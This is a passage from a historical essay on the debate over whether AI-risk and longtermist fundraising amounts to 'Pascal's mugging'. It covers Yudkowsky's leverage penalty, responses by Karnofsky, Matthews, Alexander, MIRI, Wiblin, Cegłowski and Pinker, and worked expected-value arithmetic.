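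Readers disagreed about how small a probability had to be to count as Pascalian. One took Yudkowsky to mean that 1 and 10 per cent were respectable probabilities for an existential risk and that 1 in 10,000 was effectively Pascalian. Another thought a probability became Pascalian only when it was too small for anyone to assert meaningfully. If humanity had a bright future unless one particular person won the lottery, this reader would not have called the risk Pascalian, because the chance of disaster would be minute but perfectly well known. A third, apparently Yudkowsky himself since he mentions his work on Friendly AI, would usually drop a one-off chance of 0.1 per cent and felt uncomfortable about building his life around even 10 per cent.

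Yudkowsky later clarified that his rule applied to whole projects, not single contributions. If a project has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding and costs $100 million, the average dollar buys a one-in-two-billion chance of success, but he denied that this was Pascal's Wager. He said it would be one only if the entire route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion. Beckstead had made much the same point to Karnofsky with his example of voting. This argument removes an objection to small contributions, but somebody still has to justify the 5 per cent estimate.

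### The leverage penalty

*Pascal's Muggle* takes up the puzzle Yudkowsky left unsolved in 2007. He replaced 3^^^^3 with a googolplex for most of the discussion, partly because he had seen people online approximate the original number as "a billion".

The solution began as Hanson's comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. Other readers had wanted to assign a low probability to worlds with vast numbers of victims. Hanson suggested assuming instead that what happens to so many people has little to do with what any one random person claims they can do.

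A count of positions shows why. Suppose one person's decision settles the fate of N others. Wherever this happens, one person is in the deciding position and N people are not. Someone who has not yet looked around to find out who they are should therefore put the chance of being the decider at no more than about 1/N. Yudkowsky's version was looser. He allowed as many as ten people to share responsibility for an event, and as many as ten events to settle each person's fate, so that the limit became 100/N. The expected number of people whose fate the agent decides is then at most:

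100/N × N = 100

Because N cancels out, a mugger can raise his number from a googolplex to 3^^^3 without making his offer any more attractive. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty because it lowers the prior probability of having great leverage over others without lowering that of large populations. It also gives a reason for the decline in probability that Baumann had proposed in reply to Bostrom and that Karnofsky had simply assumed in his bell curve.

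Evidence can raise the result. Take the limit as 1/N for simplicity, and suppose the mugger does something a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. The probability rises to about 10^9/N, and the expected benefit of paying him becomes:

10^9/N × N = 10^9 lives

The agent should now pay because the evidence is strong. It would pay just as readily if the mugger had named a different vast number.

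The penalty is not enough by itself. If each possible value of N contributes about one life to the expected value, the total over infinitely many values is infinite, which is the failure de Blanc had studied. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with Solomonoff's complexity penalty. A hypothesis whose program is *L* bits long then contributes about 2^−*L* × 1/N × N, or 2^−*L*, and these contributions have a finite sum. He saw no better candidate for an AI's prior.

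### The muggle

In the Harry Potter novels, a muggle is a person without magic, usually one who fails to notice it. Yudkowsky's muggle is an agent that applies the leverage penalty and refuses the mugger's offer to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent still does not believe that it can save that many people even after the mugger's clothes turn into robes with galaxies in their folds, a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream.

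The agent is right, by its own rule, to remain unconvinced. To overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, it would need roughly a googol (10^100) bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimated that the eyes deliver about a megabit of useful information per second, or about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. Nothing the agent saw could be enough, because it would always be more likely that its neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination.

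The same reasoning would also interfere with science. A few days later in Yudkowsky's story, a colleague shows the agent simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They imply that our descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people. Since people alive today could prevent that future by destroying themselves, the equations also imply that they have leverage over a googolplex lives. The agent rejects the equations for that reason alone. It would be absurd to reject a well-tested theory because its consequences are large. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint to Clough in 2007 about calculating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

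The calculation with a billion lives partly solves the problem. An agent that sees the sky open can respond to the evidence by paying the five dollars, while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky found this less stupid than refusing but "a bit suspicious". He said that if he saw strong evidence for something he had considered almost impossible, he would instead conclude that he had probably miscalculated the prior, and start again.

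The mugger replies that if seeing the sky open would change Yudkowsky's mind, he must already give the story more than an infinitesimal probability, and he should pay now. Yudkowsky admitted that his refusal was logically inconsistent. He argued in its defense that a mind with limited computing power cannot work out everything its beliefs imply, so it may discover that a prior was wrong. But the mugger would have to produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

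That advice is sensible for a person but incomplete for an AI, since somebody would have to specify when the machine should throw out its prior and what should replace it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this part was underspecified. He first called the problem "semi-open" and later changed that to "wide-open". Hanson commented that Yudkowsky had understood his old suggestion, which Hanson hadn't thought much about at the time. He agreed that a leverage factor seemed to deal with the basic problem, but expected people to come up with new scenarios that would undermine it. A later forum post, *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalising large utilities in the prior would still leave some long shots worth taking.

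### What the penalty implies for AI risk

A reader might expect the leverage penalty to help MIRI's critics, since it makes anyone's chance of saving the galaxies extremely small. Yudkowsky argued that ordinary evidence easily overcomes it. As a very rough figure, he supposed that the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. If they collectively decide whether that future happens, and each fate can again depend on as many as ten such decisions, the prior of being one of them is:

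10 × 10^11 ÷ 10^80 = 10^−68

Overcoming such a prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, which a person can gather by looking around the room. A prior of one in a googolplex would require more evidence than any brain could receive. If humanity fills the universe, only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life are lived by people on the early Earth, and what those people see is correspondingly rare.

One complication is that future civilisations might run simulations of their ancestors, so that most people who seem to live on the early Earth live inside a computer. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, one commenter had argued that the penalty would make this the most likely explanation once someone had moderate evidence for an existential risk charity. An effective charity might then spend its money on better meals at decision theory conferences, in the hope of improving life in the most heavily simulated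 parts of history. *Pascal's Muggle* denies that the penalty forces this conclusion when the stakes are as small as 10^80.

Yudkowsky then considered a donor who might be one of 10,000 people making a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Having to be one of 10,000 people among 10^11 makes this less probable by a factor of only ten million, or about 23 bits. He argued that the experience of visiting a charity's donation page and clicking the button is enough to identify such a person.

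The last step needs more support. Clicking the button is excellent evidence that someone is donating to an existential risk charity, but hardly any evidence that the charity will save the galaxies, because donors to a useless charity click the same button. The leverage penalty therefore doesn't refute the case for MIRI, but overcoming the penalty isn't enough to establish that case. Yudkowsky thought applying the post's lessons to real charities was probably a bad idea.

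His conclusion about AI risk rested on a different argument, that people who live just before an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself, should expect to find a "smorgasbord" of ways to affect the future. With medium-sized chances available, he saw no reason to pursue tiny ones. In the April post he rejected "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk, and added that it would be stupid not to work on Friendly AI when the problem so obviously needed work. But the world could be in great danger without anyone having a good chance of averting it, a situation Dai had asked about in 2011. And expecting that better projects must exist does not show which one to fund.

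### How large a number makes a mugging?

The earlier discussion had taken place in March, below *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a long reply to Karnofsky's mathematics. The post, which MIRI funded, argued that his models made existential risk charities look bad only because they treated very high returns as virtually impossible in advance. Karnofsky answered in the comments that he had never claimed the adjustment defeated existential risk charities in general. He thought it defeated a charity that made no strong arguments that it could have an impact and relied instead on a "Pascal's Mugging" type of argument, which he believed many readers found sufficient.

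Yudkowsky asked who accepted the mugger's reasoning. He had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for something he considered a fallacy, and he was fairly sure that most people on LessWrong would not pay the mugger. Another reader proposed testing the supposed believers by offering them 3^^^3 units of utility for the contents of their bank accounts. Presumably they would all refuse, but someone can refuse that offer and still accept the same reasoning from a charity they admire, so the test would not show that Karnofsky was wrong about his readers.

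The test prompted the question of whether people were saying that a factor of 3^^^3 made something a Pascal's mugging but a factor of 10^30 did not. Karnofsky had used a factor of only 10^10, about the population of the Earth, in one of his own examples. The eight-lives estimate also came up, with the remark that any reasonable person who heard it would class it as Pascal's mugging.

Yudkowsky's definition depends on the size of the number. A hundred extra bits of complexity are enough to outweigh 10^30, and 332 are enough to outweigh a googol. He thought a real mugging needs something like a googolplex, and that nothing in the known universe is large enough to cause the problem. By this standard, even Bostrom's dialogue, with its 10^18 happy days, is not a real Pascal's mugging.

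Yudkowsky distinguished this from the fault he saw in Pascal's Wager, which was using a large payoff to avoid giving evidence or answering objections. When people in the thread kept treating large stakes as the problem, he repeated three times, in capitals, the point of his 2009 post that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's Wager.

The distinction is useful, but as an answer to Karnofsky it is weaker than it first appears. Since 2010 he had used the newer name, "Pascal's mugging", for something close to the older fault, a story with vast stakes and no serious grounds for its probability. Even if the critics had used the wrong term, their complaint would be just as good under the right one. The comparison with 3^^^3 also obscures the difference between two claims the mugger makes. As one commenter put it, he claims both that enormous payoffs are possible and that paying him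 is a better way to get them than any other use of the money. Realistic evidence may never rule out enormous payoffs, but it can easily refute the claim that he is the best person to pay. A donor can likewise ask whether a charity is the best use of the money without taking a view on the size of the future.

### Seven per cent

The thread also contained a dispute about an actual number. A critic described Salamon's talk as combining a 1-in-2,000 chance with seven billion lives. Before checking the video, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument on MIRI's behalf if it gave Friendly AI no better chance than that of saving the world. He did not take on long projects at such odds, he said. He found different figures on the slides:

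- an 80 per cent chance that someone eventually builds AI
- an 80 per cent chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone
- a 40 per cent chance that people manage to develop safeguards
- a 30 per cent chance that current work is the reason they manage

The product is 7.7 per cent, which Yudkowsky reported as 7 per cent. He didn't necessarily agree with the figure, but he compared it to the odds sensible people accept when they start internet companies. The critic conceded that the figure of 1 in 2,000 came from an online discussion of the talk, not the talk itself.

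The 7 per cent estimate and the figure of "eight lives per dollar" are compatible. A 7 per cent chance of saving seven billion people is worth 490 million lives. At eight lives per dollar, that implies a total cost of about $61 million, so each dollar buys a little over a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Supporters could cite the 7 per cent and critics the one in a billion, but under Yudkowsky's rule only the 7 per cent determined whether the argument was Pascalian.

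To use the 30 per cent estimate, the critic argued, a donor must believe that humanity survives if the chosen organisation gets funding and dies if it does not. The critic thought no donor could be so confident. Yudkowsky had called the estimate "arguably too low", because anyone who eventually solved the problem would probably owe something to MIRI. But later researchers might learn a great deal from MIRI even if they would have succeeded without it.

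The critic also described a "Pascal scam", in which someone announces a 50 per cent chance that 10^30 people will die unless he receives a lot of money. His listeners don't believe the 50 per cent, but they pay anyway, because a much smaller chance would still seem to justify it. A speaker can therefore state a sizeable probability and still raise money through the reasoning of Pascal's Wager. This makes the reply that "our probability is not small" incomplete, because it gives the advocate's estimate, and a donor who doubts that estimate needs reasons to share it. Karnofsky's complaint, published by GiveWell (2011), was about rough estimates of any size.

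Yudkowsky was suspicious of the inputs too. He thought both 80 per cent figures were too low, and they looked to him like numbers someone had unconsciously chosen because they sounded reasonable. He also disliked counting only seven billion lives, since he thought the value of future galaxies overwhelmed that of everyone now alive. This was an odd preference for someone trying to escape the charge, because if the 7 per cent is sound, present lives are more than enough to justify the spending, and counting the galaxies only makes the argument look more like a wager.

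In the April post, Yudkowsky advised taking the physical logic at face value and working on the problem. That is a way to arrive at a probability, which is more than the mugger could offer, but it supports a high estimate only if every step of the logic is good, including the step from MIRI's research to a safe AI. Yudkowsky was then studying the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty in getting a self-modifying AI to trust the reasoning of its improved successor. He said that time spent on it would "possibly" turn out to have been an important step towards understanding stable self-modification.

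## 2015 to 2018: the charge reaches the press

Until 2015, most people who argued about Pascal's mugging and AI risk read GiveWell or LessWrong, and many of them knew one another. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave AI risk a much wider audience, and writers for general readers soon began making the charge too.

Dylan Evans, the founder of a company called Projection Point, made the Pascal's mugging charge by name in *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), written when the website Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. He called worrying about unfriendly AI "the smart person's Kool Aid". He retold Bostrom's dialogue about the wallet and remarked that some of the most vocal advocates of work on AI risk had discovered the fallacy themselves. He argued that anyone could get the result they wanted by inventing billions of future people, perhaps existing only in software, who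 live for billions of years and are far happier than we are. He thought clever people believed the argument because it flattered them, and that some of them also earned a living from it. He added that GiveWell refused to endorse any of the advocates' organisations.

The calculation depends less on imaginary people than Evans suggested. He spoke of spending "a few million dollars". *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's review of a book by the effective altruist William MacAskill, reports his estimate that $3,400 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves a life. At that price, $3 million saves about 880 people. About 7.3 billion people were alive in 2015, so the same money would save as many living people in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in eight million. People can reasonably doubt that it would, but they can debate this without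 counting future people.

Evans's remarks about motives don't help settle it, since people who profit from a warning may still be right. GiveWell's refusal was better evidence, but Karnofsky's main reasons for it in 2012 had little to do with tiny probabilities.

### A weekend at Google

The journalist Dylan Matthews, who had often written favourably about effective altruism, was a more sympathetic critic. He attended the movement's conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015, where a panel on superintelligent AI included Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews complained that a movement that had begun with global poverty was becoming one that funded computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding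 error" in comparison. The movement was mostly white and male, with many members in the tech industry, and he suspected that computer science majors had persuaded one another that computer science would save the world. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised the article for charity workers.

Matthews heard one answer repeatedly when he raised doubts about AI. Attendees conceded that there might be only "a very, very, very small likelihood of us decreasing AI risk", but said that this still outweighed global poverty because 10^52 future people were at stake. He reconstructed the reasoning from Bostrom's figures and then objected to it:

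- If people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers, the future could contain 10^54 years of human life, or 10^52 lives of 100 years each.
- Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, Bostrom says, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.
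- Preventing extinction therefore takes priority over other good causes, however slightly anyone can reduce the risk.
- But people make up the probabilities. A gift of $1,000 to MIRI might lower the risk by 10^−17, which would make it a brilliant donation, or by 10^−65, which would make it a poor one.
- The argument works only if someone can tell which of these figures is closer to the truth, and Matthews did not believe that anyone could.

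Matthews also argued that the same reasoning could justify almost anything. Suppose a wizard says that humans are about to go extinct unless someone gives him $10 to cast a spell. Even if the chance that he is right is only 10^−17 per cent, the expected number of lives saved is vast. Matthews called this Pascal's mugging and credited the name to Bostrom. He considered it a huge problem for anyone who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction "to the exclusion of anything else". He was therefore disputing the claim that preventing extinction should crowd out other causes, which is narrower than the claim that AI deserves some attention. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), a blog post, reprinted the passage six years later.

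### Checking the sums

Bostrom's inputs give an even larger result than he claimed. A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^−20, so the expected number of lives saved is

0.01 × 10^52 × 10^−20 = 10^30

The stated result, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10^20, which is too small by a factor of ten billion. Matthews made smaller errors. He gave Bostrom's reduction in risk as 10^−17 per cent, which is ten times too large, and the wizard's offer as 10^32 expected lives, when his figures multiply to 10^33.

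The sum can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing anyone's conclusion. That is a reason for suspicion, because it means the recommendation depends almost entirely on the figure of 10^52 future lives. *Astronomical Waste* gives a much smaller figure of 10^23 people.

The calculations for a $1,000 donation to MIRI are correct:

10^52 × 10^−17 = 10^35 lives

10^52 × 10^−65 = 10^−13 lives

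Although the two answers differ by 48 orders of magnitude, donors only need to know whether a gift to MIRI does more good than the alternative. At MacAskill's cost per life saved, $1,000 spent on bed nets saves about 0.29 lives. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, $1,000 given to MIRI does more good if it lowers the risk by more than about 3 × 10^−53. Matthews was right that donors need some reason to think the true figure is above this threshold, but wrong to suggest that they need a precise estimate.

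The break-even point is much higher if donors count only people who are already alive. A $1,000 donation to MIRI then does better only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 4 × 10^−11, or about one in 25 billion. Both of Matthews's figures are far below that. Even the "brilliant" donation would save, on average, less than a ten-millionth of a living person. The case he described therefore depends on astronomical stakes, and the charge fits it. This does not show whether the people who worked on AI risk made the same case.

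### "Stop Adding Zeroes"

The blogger Scott Alexander replied on 12 August 2015 in *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He agreed that arguments from tiny probabilities were on "very shaky philosophical ground", but said that the AI risk movement seldom used them and did not depend on them. He also thought Matthews had written down his smaller probability without considering what it meant.

To give a sense of it, Alexander told a story about a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence. A tornado sucks the researcher into the air, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building on which he lands. A newspaper then settles on his face, reporting that the 2016 presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders has ended in a perfect tie. It also lists the winning lottery numbers, which match the ticket in his pocket, and he had won the same lottery the week before.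 Alexander estimated the probability of each event, using the chance in any given second for the tornado, the meteorite and the bomb:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tornado | 10^−12 |
| Meteorite | 10^−16 |
| Terrorist bomb | 10^−15 |
| Trump runs against Sanders | 10^−4 |
| The election is a tie | 10^−2 |
| Two lottery wins in a row | 10^−16 |
| All of these | 10^−65 |

He counted the zeroes in Matthews's smaller figure and got 10^−66, so he said that Matthews was treating a successful donation as ten times less likely than this story. The product Matthews gave implies 10^−65, which makes the two equally likely, but this correction hardly helps Matthews's case.

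Alexander accepted that these numbers were made up but thought they could still be useful. His example came from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to effective altruists. It estimated that an average doctor in a rich country adds four QALYs a year through treatment (a QALY, or quality-adjusted life-year, is one year of life in full health). If the same doctor gave $15,000 a year to an effective charity, the money would buy about 300 QALYs. The estimate of four might be wrong by a factor of ten or even fifty, but the donation would still do more good. Alexander thought a rough guess was good enough if every believable guess led to the same choice, and he thought this was true of existential risk.

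This is a good answer to Matthews's claim that 10^−65 is as reasonable a guess as 10^−17. Alexander overstated it when he wrote that "nothing is ever 10^-66", since any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10^−68. But people can calculate that figure because they know how many orders are possible. Nobody has a comparable model of what a donation to MIRI achieves, so nobody can be that close to certain that it achieves nothing.

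The story is less helpful for deciding which probabilities are large enough to act on. Its figures are so small partly because Alexander measured in seconds. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pascal's Mugging* points out that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, so a rule that ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold can give different answers for the same danger depending on the unit of time.

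Alexander didn't answer the wizard argument, and his advice about small numbers makes the wizard harder to refuse. Ten dollars' worth of bed nets saves about 0.003 lives. With 10^52 lives at stake, paying the wizard is a better use of the money unless the probability that he is telling the truth is below about 3 × 10^−55. Someone who refuses to use a number like 10^−66 for MIRI needs a reason to use one like 10^−55 for the wizard. In 2013, Yudkowsky answered that larger chances are probably available too. That lets a donor refuse the wizard, but the donor would still give the money to some other attempt to prevent extinction instead of to global poverty.

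Alexander's last argument was that the case for preventing extinction applies to asteroids as much as to AI, and that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly well. That chance is far above 10^−66, but he was comparing the wrong quantities, because Matthews's figures were for the effect of a donation, not for the chance of disaster. Still, the example shows that better evidence alone would not lead donors back to global poverty charities. If someone could prove that $1,000 lowered the risk of an impact by one in a trillion, the 10^52 future lives would still outweigh everything else. To avoid that conclusion, Matthews would have to object to the stakes or to multiplying them by tiny probabilities, as well as to the guesswork.

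Alexander himself gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk. He admitted he couldn't justify this and called it a "sanity-preserving exception".

### Uncertainty and scepticism

Alexander mentioned an earlier reply by Ryan Carey, *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. Carey pointed out that MIRI, whose founder had named the puzzle, had rejected the reasoning years before. He then examined the doubts behind Matthews's tiny probabilities. Matthews wasn't sure that human-level AI was possible, that intelligence would be enough to give a computer power over people, or that an AI would act as an agent rather than merely a tool. Carey answered that Matthews had mistaken deep uncertainty for deep scepticism, and that someone who is unsure of such claims should give them probabilities closer to 50 per cent than to 10^−50.

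Carey's point is sound for the claims he listed. If each has a probability of one half and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is one in eight. But nobody can justify a similar probability for the effect of a $1,000 donation by claiming to be equally uncertain about it. A commenter on his post pointed out that it would be absurd to give such a donation a 25 per cent chance of success. The commenter agreed that a donor's probability should fall within some reasonable range, but thought it very hard to say where the bottom of the range was. The commenter had also been at the conference and had heard the argument that Matthews reported, so some people did make it, even if MIRI did not.

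Another reader asked for evidence that human-level AI would probably lead to something far more powerful, that the result would probably be bad for humanity, and that people had a credible chance of changing the outcome. Carey called the last point "harder". He listed some theoretical discoveries by MIRI, millions of dollars from "eccentric billionaires", the support of dozens of AI experts, a popular book, and meetings with officials in Britain and Germany. He conceded that none of this yet showed the path to a friendly AI, but thought such a young movement had more than a trivial chance of finding one. A third reader named this gap as the main reason for not making AI safety the top cause.

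Matthews had also suggested that work on AI risk might be self-defeating, because it was hard to tackle the problem without doing more AI research, which might bring the catastrophe closer. Carey replied that AI risk groups also worked on forecasting, strategy and policy, and that it would be odd if all of these made matters worse. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer criticism of a single organisation, such as Karnofsky's 2012 claim that MIRI's work would increase the risk.

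### MIRI and Bostrom answer

MIRI replied on 28 August, just before the conference's Oxford session. Its *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) gives Matthews's article as an example of a common misconception, that people work on AI safety because they think a disaster is very unlikely but would be terrible if it happened. MIRI held that a catastrophe was highly probable if nobody acted to avert it. Its staff said they would have put other urgent research first if they had thought the risk very unlikely. They did not want effective altruists to donate "just in case", and they expected people who strongly disagreed with them about the future of AI to work on something else.

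MIRI told donors when to stop giving, which few charities do, so it is hard to accuse it of relying on the size of the stakes. But its reply addresses the probability of catastrophe, while the attendees had conceded a tiny likelihood of "us decreasing AI risk". Matthews's calculation was also about the effect of $1,000. MIRI gave no figure for either probability.

It did explain why small contributions could be worthwhile. A single $100 deposit is unlikely to transform a child's career, but parents who put $100 into a college fund every month may still be investing wisely. MIRI thought its research was more like these deposits than like lottery tickets, because other researchers could build on it. The comparison holds if research accumulates this way, but years of work on the wrong theory may add little to the eventual solution. Donors therefore have to judge whether MIRI's research is useful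 before deciding which comparison applies.

Bostrom had added to the confusion at the conference by answering "low" when asked whether people had a high, medium or low probability of making a difference on AI risk. Matthews and others seem to have concluded that he considered the whole cause speculative. He later told MIRI he had meant that any one audience member had a low chance of saving the world, not that an AI catastrophe was very unlikely. He compared working on the problem to volunteering in a presidential campaign.

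His clarification removes one misreading, but readers could still find in his work the passage about the billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which also concerned reductions in risk. In November, *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a long profile of Bostrom in The New Yorker, mentioned his mugger dialogue and repeated his calculation. Srinivasan also retold Matthews's report from the conference and gave the same figures. She objected that the calculation made "some hypothetical x-risk" more important than people who are alive, even if the chance of preventing it was extremely remote. She did not mention Pascal in that passage, but she raised a wider concern that people can use such models to tell themselves exactly what they want to hear.

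### Wiblin's numbers

Robert Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, wanted critics to stop using the label altogether. In 2012 Wiblin (2012), in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, had compared work on existential risk with voting. On 15 December 2015 Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, argued that the charge did not address the reasons that most people in the field had for their work. He set out what one of them might believe:

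- There is a 10 per cent chance that people create a superintelligence within 100 years.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that they can solve the safety problem if they work on it harder and earlier.
- Five suitable researchers who start now and continue for their whole careers would raise the odds of a solution by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

Together the five have a 0.03 per cent chance of making such an AI significantly better aligned with human values:

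0.10 × 0.003 = 0.0003

Each researcher's share is 0.006 per cent, or about one in 17,000, and the example does not depend on an enormous payoff. As a check, Wiblin noted that five people would increase the effort then under way by 20 per cent, which implies that about 25 people were working on the problem.

For simplicity, this comparison assumes that a solution saves everyone alive and a failure kills them. A one-in-17,000 chance of saving 7.3 billion people equals about 440,000 lives saved in expectation. MacAskill estimated that a financier who gave $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation for 40 years would save about 580 lives. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, five 40-year careers cost $20 million, and each $1,000 donated lowers the risk by about 1.5 × 10^−8, or one in 67 million. That reduction is more than a billion times the larger of Matthews's two figures. It equals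 about 110 living people saved in expectation, compared with 0.29 for $1,000 spent on bed nets.

Wiblin's argument addresses the part of Matthews's argument that Alexander and MIRI had left unanswered. He gave a probability that a contribution would help, as well as a probability of the danger, and the first is large enough to matter even without counting future people. But he offered the numbers as an example of what someone might believe rather than as measurements, so Matthews could still say that they were made up.

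Wiblin's estimates are also less robust than Alexander's comparison between doctors and donors. If only living people are counted, AI safety comes out a few hundred times better than bed nets. Most of that advantage disappears if Wiblin was too hopeful by a factor of ten about each of two things, the odds of a solution and the effect of five researchers. Another tenfold error would put bed nets ahead. Advocates can ignore such errors if they count 10^52 future lives, but if they leave those lives out to escape the charge of Pascal's mugging, they have to defend each estimate.

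Wiblin said it was "completely reasonable" to find the numbers much too optimistic, and that there were strong arguments for waiting and for doubting whether present work would help or harm. He thought critics should make those arguments with evidence instead of dismissing the work with a label.

Some readers thought he was understating how often advocates invited the label. One said most of the cases for existential risk he had heard relied on Bostrom's argument, and another cited the New Yorker profile. A third predicted that the charge would persist as long as AI risk's most prominent academic supporter was known for Pascal-like arguments. Someone else called those arguments a fallback against people who think the work will almost certainly fail, and advised advocates to show that it could succeed, much as Yudkowsky had in 2011.

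### Vast stakes without Pascal

Idle Words' *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. His complaint about the stakes was close to Matthews's. In the passage that Boing Boing (2016) quoted, Cegłowski says that people who believe in superintelligence must put AI research above malaria, war and global warming, because the fate of "trillions and trillions of beings" is at stake. He contrasts this with the poverty he saw in California. He objects there to an argument from vast stakes, which is only part of the Pascal's mugging charge. He does not mention Pascal in the passage or accuse these people of relying on a tiny probability.

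Cegłowski's main arguments concern whether the danger is real. He began with the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, an example Yudkowsky had also used in 2007. Cegłowski considered their concern legitimate and thought they could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions. He then listed six premises behind Bostrom's scenario, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that an AI would want to improve itself repeatedly, and gave reasons to doubt the conclusion. He argued that greater intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier. He also argued that intelligent beings may not want to improve themselves or conquer anything, citing a brilliant roommate who mostly lay around playing video games.

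One of his objections supports the people he was criticising. Under the heading "The Argument From Slavic Pessimism", he said that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a moral code that stays fixed while an AI repeatedly redesigns itself. If he is right, a superintelligent AI is more dangerous, because people are less likely to make it safe. Much like Karnofsky's first objection in 2012, this is a reason to doubt MIRI's programme, but not a reason to worry less about AI.

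Cegłowski also distinguished the inside view, which examines an argument on its merits, from the outside view, which considers who is making it and in what circumstances. If strangers in robes made an irrefutable case that a UFO was coming, he would still conclude that they belonged to a cult. People need some protection like this because a clever speaker can make many false claims sound convincing. But the outside view works less well when the only evidence against a claim is that its supporters seem odd, as Yudkowsky had complained in 2013, and a person who relies on it alone cannot notice when it is wrong.

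Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) brought the talk to new readers a decade later and highlighted his description of AI doomerism as "Religion 2.0". Calling AI doomerism a religion is a different accusation from Pascal's mugging, though the two sound alike. Someone making Pascal's wager doubts the claim and acts because of the payoff, whereas a convert believes it. Advocates who think catastrophe is likely may be open to the charge of excessive faith, but not to that of betting on a remote possibility.

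In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2018) also objected to worry about exotic disasters, though his argument did not name Pascal's mugging. He accepted that people should sometimes act on unlikely risks. Writing about the environment, he said that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe would justify prevention, just as people buy fire extinguishers and insure their houses. The same reasoning would have required precautions against AI if he had accepted a similar figure for it. He differed from MIRI chiefly in his estimate of the danger.

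On cyber and biological weapons, Pinker asked readers to multiply four fractions: the share of people who want to commit mass murder, the share of those who could make an effective weapon, the share of those whose plans would succeed, and the share of those who would end civilisation rather than cause a lesser disaster. This is useful, but small fractions of a large population can still produce a risk that isn't negligible. If the four shares were one in a million, one in a thousand, one in a hundred and one in a hundred, their product would be 10^−13. Among 7.6 billion people, that gives about a one-in-1,300 chance that someone ends civilisation. The calculation also doesn't apply directly to AI, because the disaster MIRI feared could happen without anyone wanting to commit mass murder.

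Pinker thought that warnings had drawbacks too. He argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, and that mixing climate change and nuclear war with exotic scenarios whose probabilities are minuscule or unknown makes the serious dangers seem less urgent. This comes closest to the Pascal's mugging charge, since it objects both to the size of the probabilities and to the lack of evidence for them. But Pinker was comparing AI with other catastrophes, while the attendees Matthews described compared it with poverty. They favoured AI because they counted future people, but nuclear war also threatens the future, so counting those people does much less to favour AI over nuclear war.

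Pinker also worried about fatalism. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* disputes the passage in which he asked why anyone who thinks humanity is doomed would make sacrifices to save it. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. The risk of fatalism grows as advocates raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so the high estimate that protects MIRI from the charge of Pascal's mugging could also make its audience less willing to help. The survey is weak evidence of this effect, because it found a correlation between pessimism and self-concern, not that warnings cause either.

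## 2018 to 2022: the charge against longtermism

Matthews had complained in 2015 about priorities he kept hearing about at a conference. Over the next few years philosophers developed those priorities into longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Reducing AI risk was one of its leading causes. Critics could now ask whether a whole way of choosing causes relied on tiny probabilities, instead of having to show that MIRI did. Longtermists also published papers that stated their assumptions in numbers, so critics could dispute specific figures.

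### Two appeals for five dollars

In 2018 a writer sympathetic to longtermism imagined two people asking for $5. One claims to be a traveller from another dimension where 10^10^10^10 lives are in danger. The other, a longtermist, works for an organisation that tries to prevent human extinction. The longtermist admits that a single donation will almost certainly make no difference, but says the lives at stake make it a better use of the money than bed nets. Nobody should pay the traveller, and the writer asked whether the reasons for refusing the traveller also apply to the longtermist.

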